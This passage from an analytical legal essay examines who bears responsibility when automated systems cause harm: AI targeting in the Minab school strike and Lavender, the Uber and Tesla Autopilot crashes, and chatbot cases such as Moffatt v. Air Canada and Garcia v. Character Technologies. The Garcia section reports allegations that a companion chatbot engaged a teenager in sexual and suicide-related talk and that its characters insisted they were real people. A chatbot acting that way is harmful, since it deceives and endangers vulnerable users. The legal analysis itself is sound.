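The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. CSIS reports that Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions and that the Pentagon kept using it during the contract dispute. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Washington Post report, three unnamed people said that Maven, with Claude built in, helped find and prioritise the targets. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times account fits better with CSIS's description of what language models do in Maven. The Brennan Center says the military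 reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal, though it is unclear how much weight anyone gave the answers.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. The school's land had once been part of a neighbouring naval base.

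By 11 March, military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to The New York Times. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the building as military. Satellite images showed a fence, built between 2013 and 2016, separating it from the base, as well as a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion, also citing unnamed sources.

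According to a later Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting staff because the systems holding the information were not connected. In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) retells it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. By that account, overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

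Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In both explanations, old data caused the mistake, but they differ on why nobody caught it. If staff assumed that Maven would catch it, they were relying on the software for a check it may never have been built to make. The operators who shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had relied on each other in much the same way. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with deadly American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, and holds the Pentagon responsible.

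Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT in July attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more examination. The Pentagon still had not published a report by late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would not establish what the person had looked at before deciding.

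Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Erfan reports that Palantir has added a feature to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

### Why these systems are not autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva drafts both define autonomous weapons by whether they can select and engage targets without human intervention. Lavender does not fire weapons, and Maven does not launch a strike until a user orders one. Such software therefore falls outside the usual definitions if a person approves its recommendation before the attack, even if the approval takes a second.

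Oddly, this means a loitering munition that finds and attacks missile launchers in empty desert would normally need the Pentagon's senior review, while software that recommends 37,000 people for attack in their homes probably would not.

A lawyer could try to close the gap by arguing that an officer who checks only whether a target is male has not meaningfully intervened in selecting it. Lavender, combined with the aircraft that carried out the strikes, would then effectively have been an autonomous weapon. But the program's classification would depend on how carefully people used it, so nobody could classify it before buying it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I offers another way to close the gap, since it requires legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state could treat targeting software as a method of warfare, but the article does not specify whether it must.

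### Whether control standards should cover them

One reason to extend the standards is that a badly set threshold can put thousands of people on a list overnight, whereas a careless analyst may make a few bad nominations a week. Lists of people are especially risky because it is harder to tell whether a person is a military target than whether a tank is. A nominal approval removes little of the danger that led the ICRC to propose banning autonomous weapons that target people.

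There is little evidence that the software protects civilians well enough to make such standards unnecessary. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the software was introduced, though that alone does not prove the software caused it.

Opponents can reply that a new standard is unnecessary because IHL already applies to every attack a human approves. Decision support is also hard to define. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and some of its tools handle paperwork such as requests to share intelligence with allies. If the standard covered any software that influenced an attack, it could apply to maps and search engines. The dispute over whether Lavender is an AI system or a database shows how easily an army could argue that the standard didn't cover its own software.

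Requiring slower human checks might also lead to deaths. In Minab, people had the wrong data for years, and a program that compared the target file with recent satellite images might have caught the mistake. The IDF likewise argues that its tools inform analysts better and reduce errors.

These objections are strong against applying the whole autonomous-weapons regime to every targeting database. They are weaker against requiring armies to test software that nominates targets, measure its errors, and record what the approving officer saw and for how long, because those duties don't depend on whether the software is autonomous.

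### The reasonable commander

IHL has its own test of reasonableness, which applies whether a computer, a spy or a scout nominated the target. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. The United Kingdom and several other states understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

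In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They also said that an attack on a person is unlawful if it is unreasonable, given the circumstances and the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

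The test therefore compares the commander with a reasonable person in the same situation, not with an investigator who has months to study the file. The IDF made this point to the Guardian, saying that commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results. But the test is still objective, so a commander who never asks how often the software is wrong cannot rely on that ignorance if a reasonable commander would have asked.

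"Available" is harder to define inside a large organisation. The 2019 note about Minab was available to anyone who could open the right database, but perhaps not to anyone choosing targets. A similar problem arose in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had identified it as an arms agency. A committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. That may be fair to each of them, but it can leave nobody responsible for a failure they all contributed to.

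The UN fact-finding mission on Iran took a harder line, concluding on 17 September 2026 that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target, and that it was a war crime. Recklessness matters because the *Galić* judges held that a wilful attack on civilians could include a reckless one but not a negligent one. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A note lost between two databases looks like negligence, but the case for recklessness would be stronger if commanders knew that their data were old and that nobody had time to check them.

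### Twenty seconds and a 10% error rate

Twenty seconds is not enough for the only human check on a target, though it may be enough for a commander to approve a strike after an analyst has spent a day on the evidence and a second officer has tried to find fault with it. According to +972 Magazine, the officer making the check mainly confirmed that the target was a man. If 100 names in 1,000 are wrong and 10 of those 100 belong to women, this check removes those 10 and lowers the error rate from 10% to about 9%.

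A reasonable commander would first need to know what the 10% measures. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with a militant group, which does not always make them lawful targets. The IDF regards all members of an organised armed group as lawful targets, while the ICRC limits this to members whose continuous function is to fight. A civilian administrator with links to Hamas might therefore count as a correct result in the sample without being a lawful target.

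The commander would also need to know whether the accuracy rate is current. Lowering the threshold after the test would probably reduce accuracy. One officer told +972 Magazine that many mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a relative or someone else. Errors about who is at home add to the risk. If Lavender is right about 90% of people, and a separate system is right 90% of the time about who is at home, only about 81% of strikes would find the intended militant there, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

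An average error rate can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that 800 names in a list of 1,000 are based on several sources and 2% of them are wrong, while the other 200 are each based on a single phone and 42% are wrong. There are 16 errors in the first group and 84 in the second, so the overall error rate is 10%. A commander who knows only the average would think each person was 90% likely to be a militant, but the figure for someone in the second group is 58%.

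A system's average error rate still has some legal value. All intelligence is uncertain, and IHL does not require certainty or set a minimum probability. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought that occasional failures did not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they worked in "a very high percentage of cases". An army could argue that a tested system with a known error rate is better than an informant whose reliability nobody has measured.

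But that argument is about whether a system of precautions is adequate in general, whereas Article 57 requires verification of the particular target. Article 50 adds that in case of doubt a person must be considered a civilian. The list's average accuracy can be a reason to look more closely at someone, but it cannot replace a feasible check that could show whether this person was listed by mistake. For example, looking up whether the phone had recently changed hands might take a few minutes. Skipping that check because 90% of the list is right would breach the duty, even if the person turned out to be a militant.

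The Conversation quotes an Israeli intelligence source who called human review of every target "not feasible at all". That might be true for a Patriot crew with a minute to act, but 100 analysts working eight hours a day could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in about 46 days. An army fighting tens of thousands of militants may have good reasons not to wait that long for all of them, but it could start by checking the most dangerous and strike fewer people at first. Verification is not infeasible merely because the software produces names faster than the army chooses to check them.

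In some armies, the commander could not learn the error rate even by asking. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally, but according to Airwars, it now says it cannot tell whether any particular strike relied on machine learning.

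## Crashes of partly automated cars

A person who supervises a partly automated car has much the same job as the sailor beside a warship's automatic gun. Both have nothing to do for long periods, and then may have only a few seconds to prevent a death. But people hurt on the road can usually sue, so civil courts have had to consider how to divide the blame between the human and the company that designed the system.

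### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

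| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle outside its path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classed her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classed her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
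| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Gave up control when Vasquez took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could hardly call such crossings unforeseeable, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

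If avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 g, Uber's system was designed to wait a second in case the hazard was a false alarm. If the crash was still unavoidable after that second, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber also had the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere.

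Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with the factory braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the Volvo system would have worked. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and ran both systems together, which suggests that the precaution had been feasible before the crash.

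Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A few nights later, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away.

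Uber had made inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the reviews it did carry out caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

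### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back to the local prosecutor to consider other charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so prosecutors did not have to prove that she caused Herzberg's death.

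Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), so no court decided whether the company had been negligent. At trial, the family would have had to prove the facts in the NTSB's report with other evidence, because federal law bars the report's use in suits for damages.

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person to whom others misattribute responsibility for what an automated system did, though that person had only limited control over it. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

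Elish developed the idea from older accidents. In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading used instead was wrong. Elish expects people to blame operators soon after a well-publicised accident, before investigators have established the causes. In Tempe, the police chief said within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

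Vasquez had limited but real control, so she is not a pure example. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That is a good question when a system's first warning comes 0.2 seconds before impact. But the prosecutor told the judge that watching the road was Vasquez's "one job", and she had an unobstructed view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds.

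Elish's criticism applies better to the job itself. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber relied on them to do it alone and at night. Vasquez's lawyer said that once Uber removed the second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The NTSB similarly listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. Both Vasquez and Uber could therefore have been at fault, but only Vasquez was convicted. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Civil law may spread the blame more widely because a jury can divide fault by percentages.

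### Three juries and Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set speed or distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The driver is a customer rather than a trained employee, and the company usually defends itself by blaming the driver.

Tesla won the first two of these trials, both in California in 2023. Justine Hsu's Model S had swerved into a kerb on a Los Angeles street in 2019 while on Autopilot, and she said the airbag had broken her jaw. Jurors said afterwards that they blamed driver distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

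*Molander* concerned a Model 3 that left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire. The driver, Micah Lee, died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The survivors' lawyers blamed a manufacturing defect, according to Fortune (2023). Lee had been drinking, and Tesla blamed human error. The jury voted nine to three that there was no defect.

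*Benavides* began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving home on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

| | *Hsu* (2023) | *Molander* (2023) | *Benavides* (2025) |
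|---|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt | The driver | The driver and two passengers | Two bystanders |
| What the jury had to decide | Whether Autopilot and the airbag were defective, and whether Tesla had concealed facts | Whether a manufacturing defect affected the steering | Whether the design or the warnings were defective, and how to divide fault |
| The driver's attention | Jurors thought the driver was distracted | He had been drinking | He admitted looking for his phone; Tesla had logged earlier misuse |
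| Warnings and marketing | Tesla's warnings persuaded jurors | Outside the question put to the jury | Jurors heard about the warnings and Elon Musk's claims |
| Result | No damages | No damages | Tesla 33% at fault; about $243 million |

Autopilot locks a driver out for the rest of a trip after repeated inattention, and Tesla calls this lockout a "strikeout". According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's records showed the misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

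According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Yet the software let McGee activate it on a two-lane country road with stop signs. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe, a pedestrian and the end of the road, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

Tesla had good evidence too. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and about 66 seconds before the crash the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. He admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot.

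Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the case go to trial. She wrote that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The claim about warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). The main design theories were that Tesla failed to confine Autopilot to suitable roads or to make sure drivers paid attention (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

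### How a third of the fault became $243 million

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, according to the blog Cases of Note (2025), and held McGee two-thirds responsible. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, and jurors can assign a share to someone who is not a defendant, as they did with McGee. He had settled confidentially with the Benavides family in 2021, according to Just Auto. The rounded figures are as follows.

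| | Benavides | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | $59.1m | $70.0m | $129m |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.6m | $46.9m | $86m |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla must pay. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so a defect alone is not enough. Marquette University Law School notes that the jury heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, as well as evidence about earlier crashes and the company's overstatement of what Autopilot could do.

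How much Tesla owes depends heavily on a dispute over how to calculate the cap on punitive damages. Florida law generally sets the cap at three times compensatory damages. If that means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the punitive award would stand. If it means only Tesla's share, the cap is about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argued that Florida law allowed no punitive damages in this case. As fallbacks, it argued that the Constitution limited them to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, and that the full compensatory award should be reduced to at most $69 million. If a court accepted both fallback arguments, Tesla would owe about $46 million, less than the $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026) that Tesla had rejected before the trial.

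### Why the outcomes differed

*Molander* and *Benavides* probably ended differently mainly because the juries considered different claims. The *Molander* jury was asked about a manufacturing defect, which is hard to prove in software because every copy is normally the same, and was not asked about design or warnings. The *Benavides* plaintiffs won on design and warnings after Judge Bloom dismissed their manufacturing defect claim before trial.

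That does not explain *Hsu*, where the design was in dispute and the evidence seems to matter more. The jury in *Hsu* could reasonably conclude that a driver who had read or heard the warnings had taken the risk herself. In *Benavides*, the strikeouts gave Tesla a record of one driver repeatedly ignoring its warnings, which makes it harder to argue that warnings were enough.

The victims also differed. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. Jurors may well sympathise more with people who never bought a Tesla or agreed to its terms. But the survivors in *Molander* were passengers, one of them a child, and they lost because the jury found no defect.

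Driver distraction explains little, because McGee was highly distracted. The manual's warnings also explain little, since Tesla relied on them in *Hsu* too. California's law on defective designs is no less favorable to plaintiffs than Florida's. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff who shows that a design caused an injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California juries can also divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, but only after finding the manufacturer liable.

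Three verdicts are a small sample, and another jury might have decided any of these cases differently. The jury in *Benavides* considered 23 strikeouts without a lasting restriction too many, but it did not have to say what Tesla should have done. An engineer who wants to know how much driver monitoring the law requires therefore cannot tell from the verdict whether five strikeouts would have been acceptable.

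### The appeal and later cases

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

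The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief arguing that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Following industry custom is not a complete defence to negligence, but the argument is stronger in a design case, where jurors might otherwise find a car defective for lacking a feature no competitor offered. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

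Tesla has also warned that the verdict will discourage innovation and make roads less safe, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The harm would be serious if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. But the plaintiffs only needed to show that Tesla should have restricted where and how people could use Autopilot, not that Tesla should withdraw it.

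Few similar cases have reached a jury since the verdict. In September 2025 Tesla settled two more lawsuits over crashes in California, one of which killed a 15-year-old boy. Electrek reported in February 2026 that dozens of similar cases were under way. Some will depend on how the driver used the pedals. In a recent Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way, and parts of Autopilot were still working.

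### Judging the car as a driver

All three Tesla juries considered a product. In *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, instead alleged that the car itself had driven carelessly. His only claim was negligence. In December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt driven by software from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began to change lanes in San Francisco. Nilsson rode forward into the space it was leaving, and he alleged that it then swerved back and knocked him down.

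This approach helps a plaintiff because the trial can be about the driving. Nilsson would have needed to show that a reasonable driver would not have moved back into the lane at that moment, which a jury can judge without expert evidence about code. A design-defect claim might have required him to find the fault in the software and propose a better version. But a car cannot own money or be a defendant, so a court would still have needed a reason to make General Motors pay for the car's "conduct". Perhaps it could have treated the company like the employer of a careless chauffeur.

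General Motors had a reasonable defence on the facts. The company reported that the Bolt abandoned the lane change because a gap in the traffic had closed, and the police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right before it was safe. The parties settled in 2018, so no judge ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar comparison. It requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The wording resembles that of Britain's careless and dangerous driving offences, which compare a motorist with a competent and careful driver.

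The Act uses this standard to decide which vehicles to authorise. A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims and makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that someone was careless, although their own carelessness can reduce what they receive.

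The 2024 Act also directly addresses the moral crumple zone. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and the company responsible for the system answers to the regulator. The immunity can end if the car signals the person to take over and gives them enough time to do so.

Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have qualified, because Uber's car was an unapproved prototype and Autopilot requires constant supervision. But the Act makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, which would have affected how Tesla sold Autopilot. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

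### Driverless taxis

A company usually blames the person in the driver's seat for a crash, but it can't when nobody is sitting there. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. After stopping, it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. A careful human driving the robotaxi might also have hit her, but would surely have checked where she was before moving again.

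Cruise settled with the woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, and California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. In November 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for doing so. As in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge the company over the driving.

Passengers can still make fault harder to decide. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued the robotaxi company Waymo after a passenger opened a door into her path. She alleged that the car had stopped where it should not have and that its system for warning passengers about cyclists had failed. A jury could blame the passenger, as it might in an ordinary taxi, but there was no human driver to blame for where the car stopped.

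Waymo has also begun to defend its cars by comparing them with human drivers. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison tests how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

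## Chatbots that gave harmful or false answers

Chatbots mostly do harm through what people believe or do after reading their answers. The law has separate rules for careless statements and for dangerous products, and a chatbot could fall under either. Courts have begun to choose between these rules in disputes over an airline ticket and the deaths of two teenagers.

### An airline's wrong answer about fares

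In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week of booking. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

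Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used the term. Negligent misrepresentation covers careless statements and, unlike most negligence claims, lets people recover lost money even if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Moffatt had to prove five things.

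| Step | What the tribunal decided |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| False or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy |
| Carelessness | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another |
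| Loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if the full fare had been the only option |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers thought this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website. The argument would probably have failed even if a human had given the answer, because companies are generally liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers while doing their jobs.

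The finding of carelessness is less helpful to other companies because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers could not compare its testing with what a reasonable airline would have done. He relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. An airline that had tested its chatbot on thousands of fare questions might have had a real defence. Air Canada might also have had a contractual defence, but it never produced the relevant terms.

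In a message to other academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the law professor Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The step may have been small, because Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot could have been following a script. But this is the only one of the three disputes with a ruling that a company failed to take reasonable care.

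### Garcia and the design of an app

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with that character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. She accused Google of contributing technology and computing power.

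In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability, negligence and failure to warn. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at her son, not at her.

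The defendants had argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Florida's law on strict liability does not define "product", and its standard examples are physical objects such as cars and chairs. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for example when families blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* or video games for a death. But in 2022 a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the injured person blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea in it.

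Conway drew the same line, holding that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Some of Garcia's complaints were about the content of the conversations, which included sexual exchanges and remarks about suicide. Others were about the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type.

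The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words is easy to apply to an age check, which a company can add without changing what its chatbot says. It is harder to apply to Garcia's allegation that many characters insisted they were real people. Those statements are words, but they are also a predictable result of how the company built the characters. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other judges accept that reasoning, plaintiffs could recast almost any objection to a chatbot's words as an objection to its design.

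### A duty to prevent self-harm

People usually have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide. In Florida, a hospital can take on that duty when a patient is in its custody. But Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son, and she cited no authority for treating control over an app as equivalent to physical custody.

Conway found a duty on a different ground. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must reduce the risk or take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks before releasing the app, partly because Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text.

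Courts interpret foreseeability broadly when deciding whether a duty exists. To win at trial, Garcia would also have had to prove that the defects caused this particular death and that the company had been careless or its product defective. The parties settled before a jury could consider any of this.

### Free speech and platform immunity

All the defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Many precedents favored them. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American think tank AEI, describes a "mountain" of cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including some brought after a minor's suicide.

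Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its language model's output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words express anything. She also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves content decisions to AI.

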